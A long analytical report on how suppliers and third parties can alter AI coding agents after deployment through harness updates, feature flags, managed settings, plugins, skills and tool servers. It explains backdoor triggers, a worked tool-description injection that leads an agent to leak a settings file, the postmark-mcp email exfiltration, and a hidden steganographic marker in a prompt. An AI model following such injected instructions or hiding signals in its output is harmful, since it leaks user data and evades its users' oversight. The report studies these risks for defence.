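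A trigger phrase does allow some choice of victim. Agents read web pages, emails and files, so someone who knew the phrase could put it in a document that a particular company's agent was likely to open. This crude form of remote control would work even after the developer had lost all contact with the weights. But it could only set off behaviour already in the weights, and anyone else who discovered the phrase could use it too.

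### Offline weights on the four-part test

A developer has no power to change a model's behaviour after adoption if the customer runs it from a safetensors file with no bundled code, on a disconnected server, using someone else's inference program. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn that nobody can recall open weights after release, even if people misuse the model or strip out its safeguards. The inability to recall them is also the main attraction of open weights for a customer afraid of its supplier.

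The developer cannot make changes for chosen customers either, although a trigger could serve as a weak substitute. The file runs nothing, so it has no privileges on the machine, and it sends no data back. A model with a hidden behaviour might output a command that uploads the firm's files, but this would work only if a harness ran the command on a machine with a network connection.

### Why fixed weights don't fix behaviour

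These scores apply only to the weights, but what a model writes also depends on its prompt. A model with weights θ and prompt p assigns a probability P(r | p, θ) to each possible reply r. A checksum of the weights can show that θ has not changed, but it gives no information about p.

In the template experiment, Fogel and colleagues left θ alone and added text to p, and the models lost most of their factual accuracy. They also cite earlier work by Guo and Cai, in which changing the system prompt was enough to alter a model's behaviour persistently. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a model that does this well will usually follow bad instructions in the system prompt as well as good ones, so neither result depends on a defect in the model.

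A harness has more influence than a template because it assembles almost the whole prompt and also acts on the reply. Suppose the system prompt in a firm's coding tool tells the agent to keep error logs on the local machine, and a later version tells it to send them to a support address outside the firm whenever a test fails. The logs would then be sent out even though the model on the server is unchanged and its checksum still matches.

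Training sets some limits on what the supplier of the harness can make the model do. The model may refuse a plainly harmful instruction, and the supplier can't edit that refusal out of frozen weights. But the supplier can often get around it by wording the request innocently or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. The supplier may not need the model at all, because the harness is an ordinary program with access to the user's files. A new version could upload the logs itself without mentioning them in the prompt.

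## How can a developer change a coding agent after it is installed?

The supplier of a coding agent can release a new version, switch features on or off from its own servers, change a model it hosts, or deliver settings that a customer's administrator has chosen. If a firm runs the model's weights itself, the supplier cannot change the model. But it may still be able to use the other three methods to change the program on the firm's engineers' laptops, which can access almost everything the engineers can.

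### What the program can reach

When someone starts a program, the operating system normally gives it that person's rights. A coding agent that an engineer starts from a terminal can open any file and run any command that the engineer can, and contact any address the firm's network allows. It often doesn't need to ask for passwords, because many credentials are stored in files or in environment variables, which are named values that a program inherits from whatever started it. Hegelich and colleagues point out that this reverses an old rule of computer security, under which a program starts with no access and gets only what its job requires.

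Claude Code has an option that removes credentials from the environment of the commands it runs. The user usually has to turn it on, and Anthropic notes that it leaves GitHub tokens in place. Many companies keep their source code on GitHub, and a token lets a program act there as the token's owner.

Antivirus software runs in the kernel, so it has more power than a coding agent and can read the files of every account on the machine. But an engineer's laptop usually has one user, and the files a spy would want belong to that user, so kernel access adds little for a spy who only wants to copy the source code.

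An engineer's access rights also extend beyond the laptop to the build system, which turns source code into a finished product. An agent could add one line to a build script, which the engineer then commits along with forty other changes. A careful reviewer might catch the line, but if a colleague approves the commit, the build server will run it, perhaps with credentials the engineer has never had. Some firms run agents directly on the build servers, where they can act without waiting for a commit, and Anthropic provides settings for such unattended sessions.

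Hegelich and colleagues describe an October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that began on one engineer's machine. After a fake job test, the attackers planted a malicious copy of pyenv, a tool for managing Python versions that people usually install in their own user folder. They moved through an internal AI tool to two more engineers, took a token for deploying software, and reached the service that signs transfers. Hegelich and colleagues put the value affected at about $6.34 billion. A hostile update to a coding agent would have given the attackers a similar starting point, though they didn't need the agent's update channel.

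Some tools limit what the agent's commands can do. OpenAI has Codex run commands in a sandbox that, by default, blocks network access and allows writing only in the current workspace. This helps protect users when the model makes a mistake or follows a malicious instruction in a file. It protects them much less against the supplier, because the harness runs outside the sandbox and controls how the sandbox starts. A new version of the harness could run the same commands without a sandbox. Claude Code offers no sandbox when it runs directly on Windows.

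### A new program version

The most complete way to change a harness is to replace it. Anthropic's installer puts Claude Code in the user's home folder, so the program can replace itself without an administrator's password. On Linux, package managers install software for the whole machine, and upgrading it requires elevated rights, which Anthropic gives as the reason Claude Code doesn't upgrade those copies itself. The copy with fewer privileges is therefore easier to update silently.

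A new version can change anything in the program, including the system prompt, the tools, the permission screen and where data is sent. Users can check the version number to see that they have a new version, and most suppliers publish release notes. Those notes are the supplier's own account of the changes, and to check them someone has to compare the old and new versions of the program.

Claude Code's releases became harder for outsiders to examine in the spring of 2026. Earlier releases on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, contained a large JavaScript file that a determined reader could open and search. On 17 April, according to Anthropic, version 2.1.113 switched to a native binary, a compiled program that people can't read without special tools. Version 2.1.114, released the next day, fixed a problem with the permission dialog. Outsiders can still recover much of the code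 from the binary.

A supplier can also make the old version stop working. Zechner (2025), in *cchistory*, found that Claude Code checked at startup whether it was out of date and exited if it was. He had to remove this check to run old releases. A customer who had turned off automatic updates could therefore have found that the tool would not start. Customers can now stop Claude Code from starting if its version is above or below a limit they choose.

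### What changed in one tool's instructions

Zechner, a software developer, built his tracker because he kept noticing changes in how Claude Code used its tools. He downloaded the releases from 1.0.0 onwards, sent each one the word "hello", and recorded the request it sent to Anthropic. Each recording contained the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any text the harness had added to his message. He could then compare any two versions line by line.

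By August 2025 the latest version was 1.0.67. Some of the differences from 1.0.0 were trivial, such as repeated orders to avoid emojis. Others changed how the agent worked or what its user would see:

- The early prompt told the model to explain any non-trivial shell command before running it. The later one didn't.
- The early prompt told the model to refuse to write or explain code that someone might use maliciously, even for education. The later one restricted it to defensive security work but explicitly allowed it to analyse vulnerabilities.
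- The harness stopped sending the model a list of the project's files at the start of each conversation.
- The early description of the search tool told the model to avoid the ordinary `grep` command and use a similar one, `rg`, through the shell for some searches. The later one forbade running either through the shell.

The first of these matters for safety because a user who has to approve a command can judge it better after reading an explanation. Anthropic may have had a harmless reason. Zechner guessed that it wanted to reduce the load on its servers.

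His comparison is good evidence that one supplier repeatedly rewrote its agent's instructions within one numbered series of releases. It doesn't show how often, because he described a handful of differences and didn't count how many releases contained one. He also didn't measure how each edit affected the model, though he reported that the new search instruction helped greatly on his own machine, where he had set up `grep` in an unusual way.

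More importantly, the tracker records only what each version sent from one person's account on one occasion. If Anthropic had sent different settings to someone else using the same version, the tracker would have missed them.

### Feature flags

A feature flag is a switch inside a program that its supplier can set from a server. The supplier first ships a version containing two pieces of code, such as an old permission screen and a new one. When the program runs, it fetches the setting from the server and uses the matching code. The supplier can show everyone the old screen on Monday and switch one customer in twenty to the new one on Tuesday, without releasing a new version. Software companies use feature flags to test a feature on a few people and switch it off quickly if it fails.

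Anthropic's *Environment variables* confirms that Claude Code fetches flags in this way and lists features that depend on them. For example, the flags affect whether sessions on some plans start in auto mode, which replaces permission prompts with a classifier that blocks actions it labels dangerous. A new user's first session on one of these plans may start in manual mode and the second in auto mode, because Claude Code fetched its flags during the first session. The program file is the same in both sessions.

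The server can influence the agent's instructions too. Claude Code has a full system prompt and a shorter one, and Anthropic says "an experiment or server configuration" may select the shorter one. The user can override the choice. Anthropic also describes a cache for tool servers that stays off unless a gradual rollout has turned it on for the user's account, so Anthropic varies Claude Code's behaviour between accounts.

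Splitting up the prompt p from the earlier formula P(r | p, θ) makes clear what a customer can and can't fix in place:

p = h(v, f, s, x)

Here v is the version of the harness, f the flags it has fetched, s the settings on the machine or from an administrator, and x the user's request and files. A firm that runs its own copy of the weights and pins the version of the harness has fixed θ and v. The supplier may still be able to change f, and with it p, while the checksums of the weights and the harness continue to match.

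Flags give the supplier less freedom than a new version does. A flag that only chooses between two pieces of code can't make the program do anything else. To use it for an attack, the supplier would first have to ship the harmful code, which a researcher might find. Some flags carry text or numbers instead of a yes or no, and these are less limited. For instance, a flag that supplied part of the system prompt could add instructions that weren't in the installed program.

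Claude Code has a setting that turns off flag fetching and leaves every flag at its built-in default. Turning off telemetry has the same effect on flags. The program also skips the fetch in most sessions that get their model from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. But all of these limits depend on code that Anthropic writes and could change.

### What the exposed source code adds

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's source, but it exposed the source by mistake in March 2026, and people posted copies and guides. These let readers see how flags worked inside a commercial agent. Some large numbers that came from them are easy to misread.

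*How Claude Code actually works*, an independent analysis of the compiled program, counted 784 names beginning with "tengu" in version 2.1.81. Anthropic uses this prefix for both flags and telemetry events, which only label something that has happened, and the analysis concluded that most of the 784 were telemetry events. *Analytics & Telemetry*, an unsigned guide to the source, put the number of feature flags at more than 90. Anthropic fixed most of those flags when it built the program, so it couldn't change them afterwards from a server.

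Neither figure measures how many behaviours Anthropic could switch remotely. *How Claude Code actually works* individually describes twelve flags as affecting behaviour, so twelve is a safer minimum. These flags show that the channel reached important parts of the tool, since they include ones for teams of agents, a memory that several users share, and what appears to be a new permission system.

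Either kind of flag can keep a feature that appears in the full source code from running for customers. According to *Feature Flags & Hidden Commands*, another guide, the build process deletes the code behind internal features from the version that customers receive, so some features in the source may never have been on any customer's machine. Code that does ship may also never run, if Anthropic has left its flag off for everybody.

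Someone has to watch the program to learn what runs. *How Claude Code actually works* did some of this by routing the program's traffic through a server that recorded it. The program requested data about the user's account from Anthropic, and for most accounts the reply was empty. The paper found only one field that the program's code would act on, which let Anthropic give chosen users a much longer context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) for one model. The recorded request is evidence that a channel for individual accounts was in use, though the only purpose anyone found for it was harmless.

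Recorded traffic has limits too, since it covers only the accounts that someone tested at the time. A comment in *source dump of claude code*, a public copy of the exposed files, refers to "remote eval", which in this kind of system means that a server works out each flag's value and sends only the result. An outsider can therefore see that a flag is on for one account, but not which other accounts have it or the rules for choosing them. The same comment describes a way to set flags by hand that works only for Anthropic's staff. *Feature Gates Guide*, written for ordinary users, also lists flags that Anthropic can enable on an account but the user can't.

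The power to change the software for chosen customers is better documented for Claude Code than for antivirus software, where the Commerce Department described the danger without citing a case. The documented uses in Claude Code are ordinary product tests and don't show an attempt to harm anyone.

### Changes on the model's server

A supplier that hosts the model can replace it, add instructions to the prompts it receives, or reject certain requests, all without sending anything to the customer's machine. A recording made on that machine will contain the prompt that the harness sent, but not anything the server added.

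The server can also detect which program is sending a request. *How Claude Code actually works* found that every request showed how the user had started the tool, such as from a terminal or a code editor. For people who signed in with a Claude account, Anthropic's server rejected requests unless the system prompt began with one of three approved descriptions of the agent. This gives Anthropic some control over which harnesses those customers can use with its models. The check probably has a commercial purpose, but Anthropic could also use it to sort requests for other reasons.

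Users have trouble recognising this kind of change. After Anthropic relaxed the security instructions in the harness, Zechner noticed that Claude still refused to switch a project from one open-source licence to another. He suspected a rule on the server, but the model might equally have learned the refusal in training, and he had no way to find out.

Testing can help, but a model's replies vary even when nothing has changed. If a firm gives its agent the same fifty tasks every week, and it completes 45 one week and 41 the next, the difference could easily be chance. The firm would need many more tasks to detect a modest decline. If it did find one, it would still have to work out whether the model, a flag or a new version caused it.

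Running the weights in-house closes this route, because the harness's supplier no longer handles the model's input or output. Codex makes this fairly easy. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes settings that let users run a model on their own machine and replace the tool's built-in instructions with their own file. Even then, users depend on the harness to read that file and use it faithfully.

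### Settings from an administrator

Companies usually want to control how their employees' agents behave. They might forbid the agent to read password files, for example, or require it to record every edit. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* explains how a customer on a business plan can do this through Anthropic's servers:

1. An owner of the company's account writes the settings on Anthropic's website.
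2. Each employee's copy of Claude Code fetches them at startup and checks for changes every hour.
3. The program applies most changes to sessions that are already running.

These settings override nearly everything the employee has chosen. They can also include hooks, commands that the harness runs automatically at certain moments, such as after each edit to a file. An administrator who adds a hook can have it running on laptops across the company within an hour.

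Claude Code asks the employee to approve a new hook or a setting that redirects network traffic, and exits if they refuse. In an automated job, nobody is there to approve, so the program applies the settings for that run without asking. New standing instructions for the model don't require approval either, though they did until version 2.1.260. Anthropic now reasons that instructions are text and that the normal permission checks still cover whatever the model does with them. This is reasonable when a person approves each action, but less reassuring in auto mode.

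This route is meant for customers, who have every right to manage their own machines, but others could misuse it. Someone who steals an owner's login could send commands to the whole company. Anthropic presumably could too, because it runs the servers that deliver the settings. It warns that someone who intercepts the connection can alter the settings if the usual encryption checks are turned off. This suggests that the program accepts what the server sends without a separate signature from the customer.

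A company can run a command to check whether Claude Code fetched settings from Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic offers logs of who changed those settings. But the hook for recording changes to a company's settings files doesn't run when new settings arrive from the servers.

A company can instead install the settings itself with the software it uses to manage its computers, which also lets the operating system protect the file. By default, Claude Code still checks Anthropic's servers first, and if it finds settings there, it ignores most of those installed locally. It doesn't fetch settings from Anthropic when the user has pointed it at another company's model service or a different server address, so a firm that connects it to its own server normally wouldn't receive settings this way.

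### How six tools compare

Suppliers differ on automatic updates. According to Augment Code's *Automatic Updates*, its Auggie tool checks for a new version whenever someone starts it interactively, installs it without asking, and then shows a brief notice. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, installs new versions automatically only if the user turns this on, according to its *Automatic updates*. OpenAI has Codex check for updates at startup and advises customers to disable the check only if they manage updates centrally.

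| Tool | Source code | Automatic updates by default | How to turn them off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Closed | On with Anthropic's installer, off with most package managers | Set `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER`, or `DISABLE_UPDATES` to block manual updates too |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Open | Checks for a new version at startup | Set `check_for_update_on_startup` to false |
| Kimi Code (Moonshot) | Open | On | Change the update setting in its configuration file |
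| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | Open | On | Change the update setting |
| Auggie (Augment Code) | Closed | On in interactive use | Follow Augment's update instructions |
| OpenClaw | Open | Off | Leave the setting alone |

By default, the two Chinese tools install updates automatically, and so do two of the American ones, from Anthropic and Augment. A buyer who worried only about Chinese suppliers would accept the same mechanism from these American companies.

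Open source code makes a tool easier to check. Outsiders learned about Claude Code's flags by taking the program apart and from an accident, whereas with Codex or Kimi Code they can search the published code for anything that fetches settings. They can also build the program themselves, so they know which code they are running. Most users instead install the finished program from the supplier, and unless someone can reproduce that program from the source, they have to trust the supplier that the two match.

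Remote configuration is harder to compare than updates, because a supplier can use it without describing it. Anthropic's is the best documented of the six. Moonshot's higher default for "eligible users" of Kimi Code shows that it too can distinguish between customers, but it is unclear from its changelog whether the program or Moonshot's model server makes the choice. A firm with its own copy of Kimi K3 avoids such choices if the server makes them, but they could still affect its laptops if the program does.

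## What do plugins, skills and tool servers add?

A firm can stop its coding agent from changing by keeping it at one version and turning off the supplier's flags, but some of what its engineers have added to the agent can probably still change. Many plugins, skills and tool servers are updated separately. They also work with any model, so an agent that uses Kimi K3 on the firm's own server can still receive instructions every day from a third party's tool server.

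### How each kind reaches the agent

A plugin is a set of files on the user's machine. In Claude Code, it comes from a marketplace, a folder containing a catalogue of plugins and where to fetch them. The folder is usually hosted on a site such as GitHub. Anthropic explains that the owner updates a marketplace by uploading changes, and users then refresh their local copies. A plugin can include hooks, which the harness runs automatically, without the model's involvement. Like other installed code, hooks run with the user's permissions.

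A skill is mostly text for the model to read. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bundle built around a document named SKILL.md. When the agent judges from a skill's description that the skill would help with the task, it loads the whole document into the prompt. Only about one in ten of the 67,453 skills collected for the paper came with code files. The others could affect a computer only through what an agent did after reading them.

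A local tool server is a program that the harness starts on the user's machine. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) notes that it runs under the user's identity and has access to the user's files and environment variables, including credentials. Many people install one from npm with a single command that downloads and starts it. Once running, the server can read an engineer's source code without involving the model.

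A remote tool server runs on its operator's computer, and the user's machine stores little more than its address. The harness sends requests over the internet, and the server returns the results. The operator can change the server's program at any time, and the user has no version to inspect, decline or pin. The server has no permissions on the user's machine, but it receives whatever the agent puts in each request. If customers log in, the operator can also tell them apart and treat them differently. Of all the routes into an agent, this one probably makes it easiest to target changes at particular customers, because they have no files to compare.

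### When only the description changes

Each tool server supplies the descriptions of its own tools, which the harness adds to the prompt. The earlier formula for the prompt, p = h(v, f, s, x), left extensions out. With d for the text that plugins, skills and tool servers supply, it becomes:

p = h(v, f, s, d, x)

Even if a firm fixes the weights, the harness version v, the flags f and the settings s, someone who controls d can still change the prompt, and so change what the model is likely to do.

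Suppose an engineer approves a remote calendar tool on Monday, when its description is "Creates an event." On Thursday the tool's operator adds to the description that the agent should first read the project's settings file and copy it into the event's notes, to give attendees some context. This doesn't change any program on the engineer's laptop. The calendar server can't open the settings file, but the harness can. If the model follows the new text, it reads the file with the harness's own tool and then passes the contents to the calendar tool, which sends them to the operator.

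The model might refuse, or the harness might ask permission before each step. But reading a settings file is normal for a coding agent, so the user would have to notice what had ended up in the notes.

Security professionals call it a "rug pull" when someone changes a tool's code or description after users have approved it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) lists this among the things an attacker who controls a tool server can do. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case, disclosed by the security company Invariant Labs, in which a daily trivia tool had changed to send the user's chat history to an attacker's phone number. The paper calls this a real-world example but reports no victims. It also points out that the descriptions of all connected tools share one prompt, so one supplier's text can set rules for using another supplier's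 tools.

A checksum doesn't help in the calendar example because the new description was never in a file the engineer installed. A signature doesn't help either, because in a rug pull the publisher may be the one making the change. MCP includes a notification for changes to a server's tool list, but the server itself has to send it.

A harness could store a checksum of each description when the user approves it, and ask again if the text changes. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) surveys related proposals for signed tool definitions. The checksum would expose Thursday's edit, but it would also interrupt the user for every honest rewording, and someone would still have to judge what the new text might lead a model to do. Wang and colleagues see this need for judgment as the main difference from ordinary software, where the usual checks are run on code and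 don't require interpreting prose. A checksum would also miss a server that kept its description but handled requests differently.

### One line in an email tool

In September 2025 a tool changed in that way. Postmark, which delivers email for other businesses, had written a tool server that let agents send messages through its service. It published the code on GitHub and later explained that it had not published it on npm. On 15 September somebody else put a copy on npm under the name postmark-mcp.

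An engineer looking for Postmark's tool could easily have mistaken this package for the official one. Errico and colleagues found the same problem with Slack, the workplace messaging service. Slack had no official tool server when they wrote, but a public library of Python software offered both "slack-mcp-server" and "slack-mcp-server-v2".

Koi, the security company that exposed the copy, found nothing wrong with versions up to 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, contained one new line that blind-copied outgoing emails to an address at giftshop.club. Koi thought this domain was another of the developer's side projects.

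The code of a slightly later version, 1.0.18, appears in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), so it is possible to follow a message through it:

1. A user asks the agent to email an invoice to a customer.
2. The model reads the description of the tool's inputs, which include the recipient, subject and text but no field for a blind copy, and fills them in.
3. The harness may show the user this request, which looks correct, and the user approves it.
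4. The tool server builds the email, adds the hidden recipient and passes it to Postmark under the firm's own account.
5. The server tells the agent that the email was sent, and repeats the customer's address and the subject.

The extra address never appears in the prompt or the permission request. The copy also travels through Postmark's real service, so a firewall that allowed the tool to contact only Postmark would not have blocked it. The code in version 1.0.18 still identified itself to the harness as 1.0.0, possibly through carelessness, so the reported version number would not have revealed the update.

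The code that Snyk published did not add a hidden recipient to messages built from a saved template, so Koi and The Hacker News slightly overstate when they write that the package copied every email.

Koi's researchers found the line by reading the code after their automated scanner flagged a change in the package's behaviour at version 1.0.16. They asked the developer for an explanation. He didn't reply, but he deleted the package, and Snyk found it gone from npm by 25 September. Copies already installed kept working and still contained the line. The developer could conceivably have added it for a test and forgotten it, but he hasn't said so, and Postmark calls him a malicious actor.

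Nobody has shown how many emails he received. Koi estimates 3,000 to 15,000 a day, assuming 1,500 downloads a week, a fifth of them in active use, and 10 to 50 emails a day from each organisation. Koi calls this a guess. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads, and a download doesn't always mean that anyone used the program. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, also warns of tools that are harmless for months before becoming malicious, but this one was harmless for only about two days.

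Pinning the package to version 1.0.15 would have protected a user, but someone who first installed it on 18 September and pinned that version would have kept the malicious one. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public malware record that can warn such users, appeared on 26 September.

### How common are altered tools?

The available studies measure how weak the defences are much better than they measure how often anyone exploits them.

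Padilla, an independent researcher, searched for internet-facing tool servers in July 2026. He looked through eleven sources, including code libraries and lists of web certificates, and sent each candidate address the greeting that opens an MCP session. Over four searches, he confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them. The tests included sending commands and database queries in places where a well-built server would reject them. He reported 68 flaws to the servers' operators after checking each by hand.

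He found that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) didn't use OAuth, a standard way to control who may connect. Many of these still restricted access, some with a fixed password or key. He counted servers that offered tools without any credentials in only one search, and found 106 out of 464, or about 23%. He also counted 687 tools, across all 640 servers, that appeared from their names and descriptions to run operating-system commands for anyone who asked.

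These flaws mainly endanger the server's owner, but they matter to users too. An intruder who takes over a tool server may be able to change the descriptions and results it sends to every connected agent, without needing access to the users' machines or the harness.

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. He attributes much of this to test deployments and other temporary services. A business is unlikely to depend on many of these, so the figure shouldn't be applied to established commercial servers. But the turnover makes changes harder to track, because a server may come back at another address with different code.

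Padilla did test for rug pulls. His program asked for a server's tool list, waited 30 seconds or used one of the tools, and asked again. It recorded a problem if the tools' names or input formats had changed without a notification. A server that waits two days, as postmark-mcp did, would pass this test. A server that changed only a description would apparently pass too. Padilla doesn't report separately how many servers failed. He also left out local tool servers, which may be the majority, because nobody can reach them from the internet.

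Skills pose a different problem, since most of what needs checking is prose. Koc and colleagues studied ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent, as it stood on 31 May 2026. They compared three kinds of scanner on the newest version of each skill:

- VirusTotal, which passes files to about seventy antivirus engines;
- a static scanner, which looks for risky patterns in code and text;
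- NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which uses a language model to help assess a skill's instructions and the powers it asks for.

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the total. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry.

Much of this disagreement is reasonable, because the scanners look for different things. SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills, often because they requested broad powers, but a skill that syncs meeting notes may need those powers to do its job. The registry's automated review, which uses the scanners' results and other information, labelled only 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these and SkillSpector 14. The review caught about 50 that no scanner had flagged, using other evidence such as where a skill came from.

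The study can't show which scanner was right, because a language model gave the final labels and no human checked them for this release. The researchers work for OpenClaw's foundation and for NVIDIA, so they were assessing their own organisations' systems, though the results don't flatter either. The danger is real, however, since they cite an earlier audit of 2,857 ClawHub skills that found 341 malicious ones.

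Koc and colleagues looked at one version of each skill on one day, which is the more important limitation for ongoing access. Each update has to be screened again. If three scanners disagree this much about a skill that hasn't changed, a registry can't safely rely on automated screening alone to decide whether the next version is harmless.

Amazon's Alexa, an older assistant, had a similar weakness. It also has "skills", which are voice applications from outside developers, and much of a skill's program can run on its developer's own server. Koc and colleagues cite a study of 90,194 Alexa skills that found weak vetting and changes to the programs on those servers after approval. Reviewing a remote tool server likewise doesn't prevent later changes to its program, and the agent using it can often do much more than a smart speaker.

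### Who holds the channel?

How much control a model developer has over an extension, even one in its own marketplace, depends on who writes the extension, who decides which version users get, and where it runs.

Claude Code automatically adds Anthropic's official plugin marketplace the first time someone starts it interactively. Anthropic controls both the code and the distribution of the plugins it writes and offers there. This control adds little to its power over a customer who already accepts updates to Claude Code itself, but it matters more for a customer who has stopped those updates.

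Anthropic also runs a community marketplace, which users have to add themselves, for plugins by other people. Anthropic screens these plugins automatically and pins each one to a specific commit, which identifies one exact state of its files. When an author writes a new version, it doesn't reach users through this marketplace until the catalogue points to it. Someone who steals the author's GitHub password therefore can't send out malicious code through the marketplace without also getting it past Anthropic.

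Others can also set up marketplaces. Anthropic describes this as a way for an owner to keep sending updates from a catalogue it controls, and a company's administrator can require the marketplace on every machine. To stop these marketplaces from posing as official, Anthropic reserves certain names, and Claude Code checks the names each time it loads a marketplace. These checks would make it harder to repeat the Postmark impersonation with Anthropic's name, but they don't cover how a plugin behaves.

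Errico and colleagues report that the public MCP registry asks people who list a tool server to prove that they own a code repository or a web domain, but doesn't review their code. Users can learn who controls a listing, but may wrongly assume that someone has checked the program.

| Extension | Who can change it | How a change reaches the user by default |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own plugin in its official marketplace | Anthropic | Automatically, when Claude Code starts |
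| Outside plugin in Anthropic's community marketplace | The author, with Anthropic controlling the listed version | Through an update to the catalogue |
| Plugin from another marketplace in Claude Code | The plugin's author or the marketplace's owner | When the user asks for updates |
| Plugin from a marketplace in Auggie | The plugin's author or the marketplace's owner | Through automatic marketplace updates at interactive startup |
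| Local tool server | Whoever publishes the package | When the user or a launch command fetches a new version |
| Remote tool server | Whoever operates it | At once, with nothing to install |

The information here about Claude Code's default settings comes partly from two outside guides to its documentation, Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial* and jaan-to's *Discover and Install Plugins*. Both report that official marketplaces update automatically by default, while third-party and local ones don't. Users can change the setting for each marketplace, and administrators can set it for a whole company.

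By default, Augment Code's Auggie updates every installed marketplace in the background, whoever owns it, and notifies the user when an update succeeds. This is convenient and delivers security fixes sooner, but it gives outside marketplace owners a faster route to users than Claude Code does.

Plugins can keep updating after a firm turns off updates for the harness. In Claude Code, according to jaan-to, the setting `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` stops both kinds of update, but adding `FORCE_AUTOUPDATE_PLUGINS` keeps plugin updates on. A firm with both settings could test one version of Claude Code, approve it for the whole company, and still receive new plugin code afterwards.

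Even a pinned plugin can connect an agent to remote tool servers, including those of services such as GitHub, Slack and Stripe. Pinning the plugin fixes the address it contacts and any instructions in its files. The company at that address can still change the tool's description, or what the tool does with the data it receives, without changing the plugin's checksum.

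## Has a developer used its agent software in ways users were not told about?

This has happened at least once. For about three months in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code checked whether certain users appeared to have links to China, and hid the result in the punctuation of a sentence about the date. An Anthropic engineer confirmed this after outsiders found the code. Later the same week, Anthropic changed the agent, without announcing it, so that it waited only a minute for its user's answers. In a less certain case from 2025, Trae, a code editor from the Chinese company ByteDance, reportedly kept sending data after a user had turned telemetry off.

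### A message in the date

Claude Code's prompt includes a line that gives the model today's date. In version 2.1.90, this was a fixed sentence with the date filled in. The software developer Schmalbach compared that version with 2.1.91 and found that Anthropic had replaced the sentence with a small function that could write it in several ways (*Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, 2026). Anthropic released 2.1.91 on 2 April, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026). The function was still there in version 2.1.196 at the end of June.

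For most people the function changed nothing. It first read a setting called `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which can make Claude Code send its requests to an address other than Anthropic's. That address usually belongs to a gateway, a server that passes requests on to a model. Companies run gateways to manage their employees' use of AI, and unofficial resellers run them to sell access to Claude. If the setting was empty or contained Anthropic's own address, the function left the date line unchanged, even for a user in Beijing.

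If the setting contained any other address, the function checked three things:

1. whether the address was on a list of 147 domains, including those of Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance and of several Claude resellers;
2. whether the address contained any of eleven keywords, such as "deepseek", "moonshot" or "zhipu";
3. whether the computer used the time zone of Shanghai or Urumqi.

The two checks on the address determined which apostrophe appeared in the word "Today's". Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, published the code, which chose among four characters that look almost identical in most fonts:

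| Address on the domain list | Address contains a keyword | Apostrophe | Character code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | ' | U+0027 |
| Yes | No | ’ | U+2019 |
| No | Yes | ʼ | U+02BC |
| Yes | Yes | ʹ | U+02B9 |

The time zone determined the rest. In Shanghai or Urumqi the function wrote the date with slashes, and everywhere else with hyphens.

Schmalbach ran the function with the address deepseek.cn and the Shanghai time zone, and all three checks came out as yes. The domain list includes "cn", which matches every address ending in ".cn", the address contains the keyword "deepseek", and the time zone matched too. The function wrote "Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30." When he tried api.deepseek.com and the Berlin time zone, only the keyword matched, and it wrote "Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30."

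Four apostrophes and two date formats give 4 × 2 = 8 versions of the sentence, one for each possible set of answers to three yes-or-no questions. Someone who knows the code can read all three answers, or three bits, from the punctuation. The sentence can carry no more than that, which is too little for a file name or a password, and sending it repeatedly reveals nothing more unless the user's settings change.

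One of the eight versions is ambiguous because users with no gateway got the same ordinary sentence as users whose gateway matched nothing and whose laptop was outside the two time zones.

Anthropic also scrambled the two lists. The program combined each character's code with the number 91 using XOR, an operation that reverses itself when repeated, so "cn" became "85". It then stored the result in another encoding. Anyone reading the function could easily undo this, but searching the program for "baidu" would have found nothing.

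### Why the marker was in the prompt

Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, but many software engineers there use them anyway, often through resellers. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) relays a finding that some resellers charged as little as $12 for subscriptions that can cost $100 a month. When a customer in Shanghai, for example, sends a request to a reseller, the reseller forwards it to Anthropic from its own account, perhaps on a server in California, so the request appears to Anthropic to come from an American customer.

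Ordinary usage reports wouldn't help much, because a reseller can block or edit them. But the reseller has to forward the prompt, since that is what its customer is paying for. A mark inside the prompt would arrive with the request unless the reseller knew to look for it.

Anthropic was also worried about distillation, which is training a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. It had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba of distilling Claude. A laboratory that collected its engineers' requests at its own address and forwarded them to Claude could have triggered the keyword check.

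The marker reached Anthropic only if the gateway passed the prompt on. If the firm that runs its own copy of Kimi K3 had named its server moonshot-k3.internal and pointed Claude Code at it, Claude Code would have marked the date line because the name contains "moonshot". Claude Code would thus have classified the firm even though it ran the weights in-house, but the marked prompt would have stayed on the firm's own server.

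### Discovery and rollback

Two people found the code independently, according to Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés* (2026). A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 was searching the program for a way to restore a feature that Anthropic had disabled, and posted about the marker on 30 June. Thereallo, a web developer who had been looking into Claude Code's privacy, described it the same day. Anthropic had not mentioned it in the release notes for version 2.1.91 or any later version.

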